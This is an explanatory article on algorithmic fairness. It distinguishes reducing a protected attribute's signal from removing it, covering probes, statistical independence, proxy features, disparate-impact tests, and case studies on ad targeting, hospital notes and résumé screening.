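# Whether reducing a protected attribute's signal in an AI model counts as removing it

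## What it means to reduce an attribute's signal and what it means to remove it

A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which law or policy restricts differential treatment. Models that screen job applicants, score borrowers or interpret X-rays can pick up such an attribute from their data without anyone intending it, and developers have several ways of weakening its effect. Developers often say they have removed the attribute when they have shown only a reduction, meaning that some measured signal of the attribute is lower than it was. A claim of removal means little until the developer specifies which part of the system no longer holds the attribute and what kinds of predictor would fail to detect it there.

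A hiring model that ignores applicants' sex in its decisions may still encode it internally, where the next version of the model can use it. Even if nobody can recover applicants' sex from a model, that model may still reject qualified women more often than qualified men.

### Inputs, representation and output

Suppose a model screens job applicants, and its inputs are the facts on the application form. The model converts these inputs into a representation, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that stands in for the applicant. A final stage turns that list into an output, such as a score or a decision to invite the applicant to interview. An attribute can be missing from one of these parts and present in another.

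A classifier, such as the screening model, is any procedure that sorts cases into categories. A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict the protected attribute from the representation. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with the chance baseline, which is the accuracy reached by always guessing the most common group. If 90% of applicants are men, a probe that identifies sex with 90% accuracy does no better than always guessing "man".

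Statistical independence is a stricter standard. A representation Z is independent of an attribute A when Z has the same distribution in every group, so knowing someone's Z doesn't change the odds that they belong to a particular group. Probe accuracy can be at the chance baseline even when Z and A are not independent. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the representation is a single number, which is 1 for 270 of the men and 60 of the women and 0 for everyone else. Women make up 18% of the applicants with a 1 and 6% of those with a 0. "Man" is the better guess in both cases, so no probe of any kind can exceed 90% accuracy, which is what guessing "man" for everyone achieves. But a rule that invites everyone with a 1 invites 60% of the women and 30% of the men.

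One remedy is to score the probabilities a probe assigns as well as its guesses. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) define protection this way in *LEACE*. A representation guards the attribute against a chosen family of predictors if none of them achieves a lower expected loss (a penalty for wrong or overconfident answers) than the best constant predictor, which ignores the representation and gives the same answer for everybody. If the family contains only predictors that use weighted sums, the protection is linear, and more complicated patterns may survive. If it contains every possible predictor and the loss is the standard logarithmic one, the representation must be fully independent of the attribute to guard it.

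The error measure matters for numerical quantities too. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) considers a representation that stores only the square of a normally distributed quantity centred on zero. The representation carries information about the quantity's size, but no predictor using it can achieve a lower average squared error than always guessing zero.

### Four claims that people confuse

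When a developer says that an attribute is gone, the statement could mean any of the following.

| Short name | What the developer claims | Where one would look |
|---|---|---|
| Not an input | The model does not receive the attribute | The inputs |
| No influence | The attribute does not change the outputs | The outputs |
| Not recoverable | Predictors of a stated kind cannot recover the attribute from the representation | The representation |
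| No return | The attribute cannot regain influence after someone changes or reuses the model | Later versions and new uses |

"Not an input" implies none of the others. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness" and judge it ineffective, because other features can predict the attribute. Such features, which may include a college or a postcode, are called proxies. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, also note that a predictor that never receives the attribute can still be biased if the remaining inputs are correlated with it.

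The other claims can be true even when the attribute is an input. A model can receive the attribute and give it a weight of zero. A model can also use the attribute to help hide it. In *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019), the encoder (the part that computes the representation) takes the attribute as an input and is meant to produce a representation independent of it.

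People use "no influence" for two different findings: that the attribute has no influence in the strict sense, and that there is no outcome gap. Strictly, influence is how much the outputs change when the attribute, or a cue to it, changes and everything else stays fixed. An outcome gap is a difference in decisions or error rates between groups, whatever its cause. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. A model's outputs may not change at all when only the attribute changes, yet still correlate with the attribute because the condition the model predicts does. For example, an accurate detector of breast cancer will flag more women than men.

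### What independence guarantees

Full independence is the strictest form of "not recoverable", and it settles a good deal about the outputs. The reason is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, which holds that no computation on Z can add information about A that Z lacks. If a model computes its output Ŷ from Z alone, then

I(A; Ŷ) ≤ I(A; Z),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity tells about another and equals zero exactly when the two are independent. Set the right-hand side to zero and the left-hand side must be zero as well. The argument also works without the symbols. Every decision rule picks out some set of Z values to approve. If Z has the same distribution in each group, the same share of each group falls within that set, whichever set the rule picks.

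Researchers call equal approval rates demographic parity, written as P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Zhao and Gordon define the demographic parity gap as the absolute difference between the two rates. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* uses the data-processing inequality to prove that if a representation is independent of the protected attribute A, the gap is zero for any downstream algorithm that uses only that representation.

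The guarantee holds only if the final stage works from Z alone, so it no longer applies if that stage also receives the attribute, uses other inputs, or applies a different cut-off to each group.

The guarantee also fails if "independent" means only that one kind of probe found nothing. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a counterexample. Four equal clusters of people sit at the corners of a square centred on zero, with one group at two opposite corners and the other group at the remaining two. Both groups have the same average position, so a linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, learns to ignore the representation when trained in the standard way. But suppose a downstream classifier sorts people into four categories, one for each corner, by computing a weighted sum for each category and picking the highest. Picking the highest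 is not itself a weighted sum, and the resulting category completely reveals the group. Ravfogel and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this leak cannot occur when the downstream classifier has only two categories. A developer who has protected a representation only against linear probes has no such assurance if the model chooses among many answers, as language models do.

### Decisions can ignore what the representation holds

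The data-processing inequality works in only one direction. If the outputs show no trace of the attribute, the representation may still contain it. For example, suppose a representation consists of two numbers, skill and a group code. The first rule in the table approves anyone whose skill is 70 or more, without using the group code. The second adds 20 points to skill if the group code is 1, then applies the same cut-off.

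| Applicant | Skill | Group code | Rule that reads skill only | New rule: skill + 20 × code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 0 | Approve | Approve |
| Q | 80 | 1 | Approve | Approve |
| R | 60 | 0 | Reject | Reject |
| S | 60 | 1 | Reject | Approve |

Under the skill-only rule, changing a person's group code never changes the decision, and the rule approves 50% of each group, so "no influence" is true on either reading. But a probe on the second number correctly identifies every applicant's group, and the new rule, built on the same representation, approves 50% of one group and 100% of the other. In a paper on auditing a drone-video benchmark, Su and Zhang prove more generally that a quantity can be perfectly readable from a representation even when intervening on that quantity never changes the classifier's answer.

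A trained model's predictions can also become less biased while its internal representation stays the same. In one experiment in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov kept the internal weights of RoBERTa, a language model, fixed and trained only a final layer to predict people's occupations from their biographies. The training data had equal numbers of women and men in each profession. Several measures of gender bias in the predictions fell, but the representation still contained whatever information about gender it had before, because the internal weights had not changed.

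*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) deliberately builds the two-number arrangement. During training, it divides the representation into a "Fair Space", the only part that reaches the classifier, and a "Sensitive Space", which collects information about the attribute. In a test on face photographs, the classifier predicted whether a photograph carried the label "attractive", and gender was the protected attribute. The demographic parity gap fell from 52.8 to 18.3 percentage points, while average precision, a measure of predictive quality, fell by about four points. Probes can recover the attribute from the Sensitive Space, but a nonlinear probe can also recover it from the Fair Space, so the separation is less clean than in the toy example. The method therefore greatly reduces the outcome gap without erasing the attribute from either part of the representation.

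### Changing or reusing the model

The simplest kind of reuse keeps the encoder unchanged and trains a new final stage on the same representation, Z, for the same population. In this case "no return" is equivalent to full independence, at least if the worry is a gap in decision rates. If Z is independent of the protected attribute, no final stage can produce a gap. Without independence, some set of Z values is more common in one group than in the other, and a rule that approves exactly that set produces a gap.

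Orgad and colleagues tested whether gender bias returns when a debiased model is retrained. They measured bias as the correlation, across professions, between the share of women in a profession and the gap between women and men in how often the model recognized that profession correctly. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on a gender-balanced sample lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32. They then froze the language model and retrained only the final layer on the original, unbalanced data. The correlation rose to 0.70, close to the 0.78 of a model that had never been trained on the balanced sample, which suggests that balancing had mostly changed the final layer. Deleting names and gendered words from the training text had lowered the correlation only to 0.70, but it was still 0.71 after retraining. A probe also extracted less gender information from the model trained on this scrubbed text than from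 the one trained on the balanced sample.

Reductions sometimes survive when a model is reused for a new task. Shkabrii and colleagues learned a Fair Space for one facial trait, fixed it, and then trained a new final layer on it to predict age. They used no gender labels in this second step. With features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, the parity gap was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for ordinary training. Much of the benefit carried over to age prediction, but the result doesn't rule out a worse outcome on another task.

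Even a representation that is exactly independent of the protected attribute in one population may not be independent of it in another. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier built on it across all possible populations. Unless a representation gives everyone the same value, it gives different values to at least one member of one group and one member of the other. In a population made up only of people like these two, a classifier that approves the first value and rejects the second approves all of one group and none of the other.

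The effect also appears under milder conditions. Parikh and colleagues trained a representation to be independent of group membership on data where both groups had the same rate of positive outcomes. When they evaluated it after discarding 75% of the positive cases from one group, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Retraining the whole model weakens the guarantee further, because the original inputs still contain proxies that the encoder can use to relearn the attribute. Retraining on data that looks harmless offers limited reassurance. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports tests of language models fine-tuned on examples that were each appropriate in their own context. On tests of gender equality, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. These tests measured behaviour, not stored information, so they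 do not show whether an old association resurfaced or the models learned to apply a new habit in the wrong place. Either would break a promise of "no return". Such a promise can only cover stated changes to the model and a stated population.

### Independence does not secure every kind of fairness

Suppose a developer does achieve full independence. Two groups of 100 people apply for a programme, and 40 people in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2 are qualified. The representation is each person's rank within their own group, with every qualified person ranked above every unqualified one. Ranks have the same distribution in both groups, so they are independent of group membership. A decision rule approves the top 30% of each group.

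| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40 | 20 |
| Approved | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified people approved | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Unqualified people approved | 0 of 60 (0%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

Approval rates are equal, so demographic parity holds. But a qualified person in Group 1 has a one-in-four chance of rejection, and a qualified person in Group 2 has none. The rule violates equalized odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues introduced. Writing Y for the true outcome (here, being qualified), equalized odds requires

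P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

Qualified people must have the same approval rate in both groups, and so must unqualified people.

No other rule that satisfies demographic parity could lower the sum of the two groups' error rates in this example. Parikh and colleagues cite a bound showing that, for every predictor that satisfies demographic parity, this sum must be at least the difference between the groups' rates of positive outcomes. That difference is 20 percentage points here. The rule wrongly rejects 10 people in Group 1 and wrongly approves 10 in Group 2, so its error rates add up to exactly 20 points.

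Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which in this example would approve 40 people in one group and 20 in the other. Their objection depends on an accurate record of who is qualified. If past discrimination shaped that record, a model that reproduces it perfectly may be accurate and still unfair, as Shkabrii and colleagues note. The choice of which criterion a programme should meet is not a mathematical one.

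The same example shows that independence does not imply "no influence" in the strict sense. If the qualification bar is the same for everyone, a person who just clears it is at the 60th percentile of Group 1 or the 80th percentile of Group 2. With the cut-off at the 70th percentile, moving that person from Group 1 to Group 2 and changing nothing else turns a rejection into an approval. The encoder used each person's group to make the representation carry no information about group.

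An observer with outside knowledge can also recover the attribute. Group can't be inferred from rank alone, but an observer who knows that a person is qualified and ranked between the 60th and 80th percentiles can conclude that the person belongs to Group 1. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a weaker version of this problem in hospital chest X-rays. They used linear erasure to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis in question, but chest-tube status remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A claim that an attribute is "not recoverable" therefore has to specify what else the person trying to recover it knows.

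Making a representation more independent of a protected attribute does more harm in some cases than in others. Parikh and colleagues report probe results as AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one category above a random member of the other, with 0.5 meaning chance. On a Dutch tabular benchmark from which they had removed half the positive cases in one group, pushing the representation towards independence lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.52 and the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but it also raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the model's AUROC on its actual task from 0.90 to 0.71. On two chest X-ray tasks, the equalized-odds gap fell by roughly half, but the probes still scored 0.62 and 0.64, so they could still predict the attribute better than chance.

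The team also tried requiring the representation to have the same distribution across groups only among people with the same true outcome, so it could still differ between groups overall. Meeting this requirement exactly would guarantee equalized odds. On the Dutch data, the equalized-odds gap fell to 0.03 and task AUROC stayed at 0.89, but a probe could still predict group membership with an AUROC of 0.68. Some of that signal has to stay when the outcome is more common in one group than another. A useful yes-or-no predictor that meets equalized odds must then approve the groups at different rates, so its decisions carry some information about group membership.

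## Deleting the attribute from the data and finding what still reveals it

Fairness through unawareness means deleting the protected attribute's column before training. If the model's output depends only on its inputs, this guarantees that two people whose remaining data are identical get the same result, whatever their groups. But a learning algorithm can often reconstruct the missing column from proxies, and Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reports that this is why few researchers favour the approach.

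Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini warned in 2008 that a rule refusing loans in certain postcodes can work as a rule about race when combined with knowledge of who lives there. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues trace the idea to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that hired on the basis of school diplomas and intelligence-test scores, both strongly correlated with race. They argue that using a proxy with the same effect as the attribute is, in practice, using the attribute.

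This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a lender has approved 70% of applicants from Group A and 40% from Group B, regardless of where they live. The groups are the same size, but 80% of Group A live in the north of the city and 80% of Group B live in the south. If a model is trained on these decisions with the group column included, the district adds no useful information, because each group's approval rate is the same in both districts. Without the group column, the district becomes informative, because the lender approved 64% of northern applicants and 46% of southern ones. A model that scores applicants by their district's approval rate gives Group A an average of 60.4% and Group B an average of 49.6%. Deleting the group column reduces the gap from 30 points to about 11, but it also makes the model rely on the district, which it would not otherwise have used. Adding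 other data that correlates with group membership would move the gap back towards 30 points.

### Testing how well the other columns predict the attribute

Feldman and colleagues proposed a test that an auditor can run without seeing the model. The auditor trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the remaining columns and measures its balanced error rate (BER), the average of its error rates in the two groups:

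BER = ½ [P(guess 1 | group 0) + P(guess 0 | group 1)].

Guessing the same group for everyone gives a BER of 50%, however unequal the groups are. BER can therefore show a signal that accuracy misses. In the earlier example of 900 men and 100 women, 30% of the men and 60% of the women had a representation of 1, and no classifier using it could beat the 90% accuracy of always guessing "man". But guessing "woman" for everyone with a 1 and "man" for everyone else is wrong for 40% of the women and 30% of the men, so its BER is the average of the two, 35%.

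The authors connect BER to the 80% rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In their version, a process has disparate impact if the selection rate of the disadvantaged group is at most 80% of the other group's rate. Suppose a decision rule selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and breaks the 80% rule. It must then select at least 1.25β of the other group. Now treat the decision as a guess about group membership, guessing "advantaged" for everyone selected and "disadvantaged" for everyone rejected. The guess is wrong for β of the disadvantaged group and for at most 1 − 1.25β of the advantaged group, so

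BER ≤ ½ (β + 1 − 1.25β) = ½ − β/8.

If β is 40%, the threshold is 45%. When the best possible predictor of the attribute has a BER above 45%, no rule that uses only those columns and selects at least 40% of the disadvantaged group can violate the 80% rule. A BER below the threshold indicates that some rule could violate it, but doesn't show that the developer's own model does.

In experiments on a firefighter promotion exam, German credit records and US income records, the test worked much as the theorem predicts. A few data sets passed the test but still led to disparate impact, and these were very close to the threshold.

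The certificate has two weak points. First, it requires the best possible predictor, and an auditor who tries one classifier and fails may just have chosen a poor one. Feldman and colleagues note that better classifiers make the test more sensitive. Second, the threshold approaches 50% as β shrinks, so the test offers little protection where a process selects very few people. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves a related result about judging a decision rule by its own BER, which can be 50% even when the rule has disparate impact. A rule that accepts 1% of one group and nobody from the other has a BER of 49.5% and the worst possible selection ratio.

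### How weak proxies add up

An auditor might instead check the columns one at a time and drop any that predicts the attribute well, but this can leave nearly all the information about the attribute in place. For example, two groups of equal size might differ on a set of independent yes/no features, each present in 60% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2. Each feature alone has a correlation of only 0.2 with group membership and identifies a person's group correctly 60% of the time.

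By Bayes' rule, each feature that a person has multiplies the odds of their being in Group 1 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each feature that they lack divides the odds by 1.5. Someone with seven features out of ten has odds of 1.5⁷⁻³, about 5 to 1. The best strategy is therefore to guess Group 1 for anyone with more than half the features, guess Group 2 for anyone with fewer, and toss a coin for ties. If K is the number of features that a member of Group 1 has out of n, the accuracy is

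P(K > n/2) + ½ P(K = n/2).

With ten features, the first term is 63.3% and the second is half of 20.1%, which makes 73.3%.

| Number of features | Average number present, Group 1 | Average number present, Group 2 | Typical spread within a group (standard deviation) | Group identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | about 73% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 3.5 | about 92% |
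| 100 | 60 | 40 | 4.9 | about 98% |

The distance between the two groups' averages grows in proportion to the number of features, but the spread grows only with the square root of that number, so the groups overlap less as features are added. A hundred features that are each split only 55% to 45% identify the group about 84% of the time.

These figures depend on the features being independent within each group. Ten copies of one feature reveal no more than one copy, and because columns in real data overlap, a hundred of them will often fall short of 98%. Dependence can also make features reveal more together than they would if they were independent. Suppose features X and Y each occur in half of each group, but everyone in Group 1 has both or neither and everyone in Group 2 has exactly one. Neither feature alone helps identify the group, but the pair reveals it perfectly. In a more realistic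 example from Tschantz, the language someone speaks at home is a much stronger clue to whether they are an immigrant once you know which country the home is in.

Altering the columns instead of dropping them has the same problem. Feldman and colleagues replace each person's value with the value at the same rank in a distribution shared by all groups, so someone at the 95th percentile of their own group gets the shared distribution's 95th-percentile value. After a full repair, each column has the same distribution in every group. On the income data, this lowered the classifier's balanced accuracy at its real task from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, balanced accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Because the method repairs each column separately, it would leave the both-or-neither pattern unchanged.

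### An advertising system and hospital notes

Facebook provided a large real-world test of deletion in 2019. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people and found other users who resembled them. To settle a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, the company built a separate version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. It ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and zip code.

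Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists of 10,000 New York voters and ran the same advertisement to the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, the people reached were 96.1% women with the original tool and 91.2% with the version that ignored gender. When it contained only men, the shares of men were over 99% and over 95% respectively. The team also built a Special Ad audience from Facebook's own employees, as an employer seeking similar recruits might do. Men made up 88% of the people reached by a job advertisement shown to that audience, compared with 54% for an audience built from random users.

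The evidence on race is weaker because Facebook did not report the race of the people it reached. The researchers instead estimated how much each audience overlapped with large lists of North Carolina voters. A Special Ad audience built from Black voters included about 62% of the reachable Black voters on those lists and 12% of the white voters. Most people in the audiences did not appear on the lists, so the researchers call this result suggestive.

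Facebook's delivery system, which chooses who within an audience sees an advertisement, also affected the gender figures. When the researchers used an audience built from random users, 72% of the people shown advertisements for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those shown advertisements for AI jobs were men. The comparison between the two tools is still informative because the researchers ran the same advertisement with both. Sapiezynski and colleagues attribute the result to the many other inputs that correlate with the deleted ones. They do not accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or breaching the settlement.

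Their results bear on a rule the US housing department proposed in August 2019, which would have given a defence to companies whose models did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected classes. A model with a hundred 60/40 features could arguably meet that description, since no single feature is a close proxy. In 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to withdraw Special Ad Audiences and build a system that adjusts who sees certain advertisements.

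Text can also reveal an attribute after the words that state it are deleted. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied nursing notes on about 28,000 patients at a Boston hospital and 30,000 at one in New York, all of whom had described themselves as Black or white. They removed words that state a patient's race, and from the New York notes they also removed neighbourhoods, area codes and hospitals that hinted at it. Classifiers trained on the redacted notes still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes lowered the score only to 0.73.

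Human readers may not notice such cues. When 42 physicians each read ten redacted notes, they identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. These notes don't allow a fair comparison between physicians and the model, because the researchers deliberately chose four that the model classified correctly, four that it misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain. The model would therefore have scored about 50% on the same ten.

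Adam and colleagues then simulated how a treatment model might use the hidden signal. They randomly assigned a medical condition to half the patients in a balanced sample and made its treatment less common among Black patients. A model trained on the redacted notes and the condition recommended the treatment less often for Black patients. A 30-point gap in the training decisions produced a gap of nearly 10 points in the recommendations. Because the experiment paired real notes with invented treatment decisions, it shows that bias can pass through redacted text but doesn't measure how much this happens in any hospital.

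### Résumés without names

Adam and colleagues had to train classifiers to detect race, but more recent language models can infer a protected attribute from a text when asked. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found this with résumés that had no names, as if an employer had already removed them. The researchers used a language model to write 100 résumés matched to real Singapore job listings. They then made 40 variants of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), making 4,100 résumés including the originals. The variants for each job had identical work history and qualifications.

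The researchers measured how well models guessed the intended group using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed members of a group and people wrongly placed in it. F1 was between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. They then removed the cues from the résumés step by step and tested one model, Gemini 3 Flash:

| Cues left in the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
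|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

In the gender column, the cues look like weak proxies that add up. For ethnicity, languages alone were enough. The score fell to 0.130 when the researchers removed languages, but they removed them last, after every other inserted cue had gone. This sequence of removals did not test the effect of deleting only languages from an otherwise complete résumé, which might still reveal ethnicity by mentioning volunteering at a mosque.

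The cues also affected hiring choices. The researchers asked 18 models to choose between each marked résumé and the same résumé without the added section. On average, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. Because some activities could be relevant to a job, the researchers repeated the comparison on four models, adding only a line listing languages to résumés for jobs that did not ask for any. All four models chose the Chinese-associated version most often. The gap in win rates between the most and least favoured language groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points, depending on the model.

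*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) found an unintended cue in German-language résumés. The researchers took 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching service and paired each with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. They asked language models to write a résumé for each pair, giving 1,200 per model. They then deleted the names and personal details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and tested it on résumés from profiles it had not seen.

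| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Chance accuracy is 50% in every case. The strongest clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often when the applicant had a woman's name. For men, GPT-4o-mini favoured *Fachmann* or its female equivalent. The researchers' neutralizing step merged those two forms into one, but the text still showed that the model had used one of them instead of *Fachkraft*. A classifier that considers single words could barely detect ethnicity, though a more powerful one might find more. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out when they ask a language model for help, which would keep the cue out of the text.

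Synthetic résumés make causes easy to identify. When two documents differ only in a list of hobbies, any consistent difference in a model's response comes from the hobbies. They are much less useful for estimating how common the problem is. Tan and colleagues chose their cues from recognizable stereotypes and checked that people could recognize them, which partly explains the high recovery scores. Many real applicants would give weaker or contradictory signals, but real résumés also contain clues that the experiment held fixed, including schools, career breaks and writing style. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate the problem, so Tan and colleagues treat their figures as a measure of how vulnerable models are to salient cues and warn against using them as estimates of discrimination in actual hiring.

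### Proxy, legitimate factor or part of the attribute

Developers who find the columns that predict an attribute still have to decide which ones to remove. In the nursing notes, the word "sickle" was one of the best predictors that a patient was Black, but it also refers to a disease that doctors need to know about. Tschantz discusses a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, used to predict who will develop sickle-cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race because it is much more closely connected with the disease.

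Correlation alone is too broad a definition of a proxy. Tschantz observes that almost any interesting variable correlates somewhat with race, and that the correlation can be strong in one city and absent in the surrounding state. He separates whether a feature can predict the attribute from whether a model uses that feature, and holds that proxy discrimination generally requires both.

One proposal is to ask why the feature is useful. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz use "proxy discrimination" only for cases where a feature is predictive because it is associated with the protected attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) compares this definition with causal ones. The district in the lending example fits the definition, since district had no connection with approval among people of the same group. The sickle-cell variant does not, because it predicts anaemia within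 every group. Checking whether a feature is predictive within groups is a useful first step, but the result will be mixed for many features. For example, membership of a robotics club may indicate technical interest and also suggest that the applicant is male.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to distinguish two kinds of feature that a protected attribute influences. A feature is "resolving" if people accept that influence as non-discriminatory, and a "proxy" if they think the feature should not affect the decision. In graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, for example, 44% of men and 35% of women were accepted. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. People who regard department choice as resolving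 will see no discrimination in the overall gap, but others can agree on the numbers and still object because they reject that label. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that statistics alone cannot generally settle such a dispute, since two different causal diagrams can produce exactly the same data.

Their analysis also shows that deleting a proxy is enough if the proxy has no effect on any remaining feature. Suppose speaking another language at home lowers an applicant's score on a written test by 5 points, and an employer has decided that home language should not matter. Deleting the language column leaves the 5-point penalty in the test score. The employer can correct for it by keeping the column and using it to add the 5 points back. More generally, let the remaining feature be X = αA + βP + noise, where A is the attribute and P the proxy, and let the model's score be λ₁P + λ₂X. When P is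 set to a value p, it contributes (λ₁ + λ₂β)p to the score, which is zero when λ₁ = −λ₂β. This correction requires a reliable estimate of β and does not remove any direct effect of A on X.

Tschantz objects that a proxy need not be an effect of the attribute. An employer who wants to avoid staff with high healthcare costs might ask whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness and low costs, so the question works as a proxy even though the willingness does not result from the low costs.

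Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject an assumption behind the causal diagrams. An arrow from sex to department choice assumes that sex is a trait separate from its social consequences, and that those consequences could change without changing what "sex" means. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, the pattern of which subjects women study is part of the category rather than a proxy for it, and deleting the "sex" column would remove a label but leave much of the category in the data. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a social group. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes these diagrams as supplying the information needed to debate which practices are discriminatory.

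Kilbertus and colleagues had already conceded part of this point. They call interventions on race or gender notoriously hard to conceptualize and prefer to work with observable features such as names. That makes the calculations manageable, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see the same error in treating a name as a proxy, because doing so still assumes that the name stands in for something separate from it.

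Their objection doesn't affect Feldman's test or the arithmetic of weak proxies, because both concern a recorded label, and whether other columns predict that label is a factual question. It applies to a developer who finds that nothing predicts the label and announces that gender has gone from the data. It also means someone has to decide, feature by feature, what the model may use. In the Boston notes, nurses mentioned a husband for 64% of married white women and 50% of married Black women, and a hospital could delete that word without losing much. Mentions of bruising and redness were strong signs that a patient was white, perhaps because staff overlook these symptoms on darker skin. Deleting those words would hide race a little better, but the model would also lose symptoms that matter to treatment, and any failure to record them for Black patients would continue.

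## Measuring how much the attribute changes a model's decisions

Even a complete list of proxies doesn't show how much the attribute affects a model's decisions. There are two basic tests for this, and a model can pass either one and fail the other. A matched-pair test measures the attribute's influence by giving the model two inputs that differ only in a cue to the attribute, such as a name, and comparing the outputs. A comparison of group outcomes measures the gap in how often each group gets a favorable decision from the model on real cases.

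### The matched-pair test

Economists developed the method to study human employers. If a survey shows that employers hire Black applicants less often than white applicants with similar qualifications, the employers may have seen differences that the survey didn't record. Some researchers sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and actors who know the purpose of a study may behave differently. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by sending employers fictitious résumés.

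They adapted real résumés from job-search websites and sorted them into higher and lower quality. They used Massachusetts birth records to find first names that were much more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not readily associate with one race. For most job advertisements, they chose four suitable résumés, two of each quality. They randomly assigned Black-sounding names to one résumé of each quality and white-sounding names to the other two, then recorded which applicants the employers contacted for an interview.

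Employers responded to 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. The names were assigned at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain the 3.2-point gap, which was about as large as the benefit of eight more years of work experience. Higher-quality résumés had a callback rate of 10.8%, compared with 8.5% for lower-quality ones, when the name sounded white, but only 6.7% compared with 6.2% when it sounded Black.

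The test is easier to run on a model. An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, but a model that starts afresh each time can process both. The same procedure works for any written case, including a mortgage application:

1. Choose the decision to test and collect realistic cases that cover the range the model will handle.
2. Make two versions of each case, A and B, that differ only in the cue.
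3. Check that the cue suggests the attribute and as little else as possible.
4. Run the two versions separately with the same settings, and repeat the runs if the model's answers vary.
5. Count the pairs in which only version A succeeds (n_A) and those in which only version B succeeds (n_B).

With n pairs in total, the gap between the two success rates is

gap = (n_A − n_B) / n.

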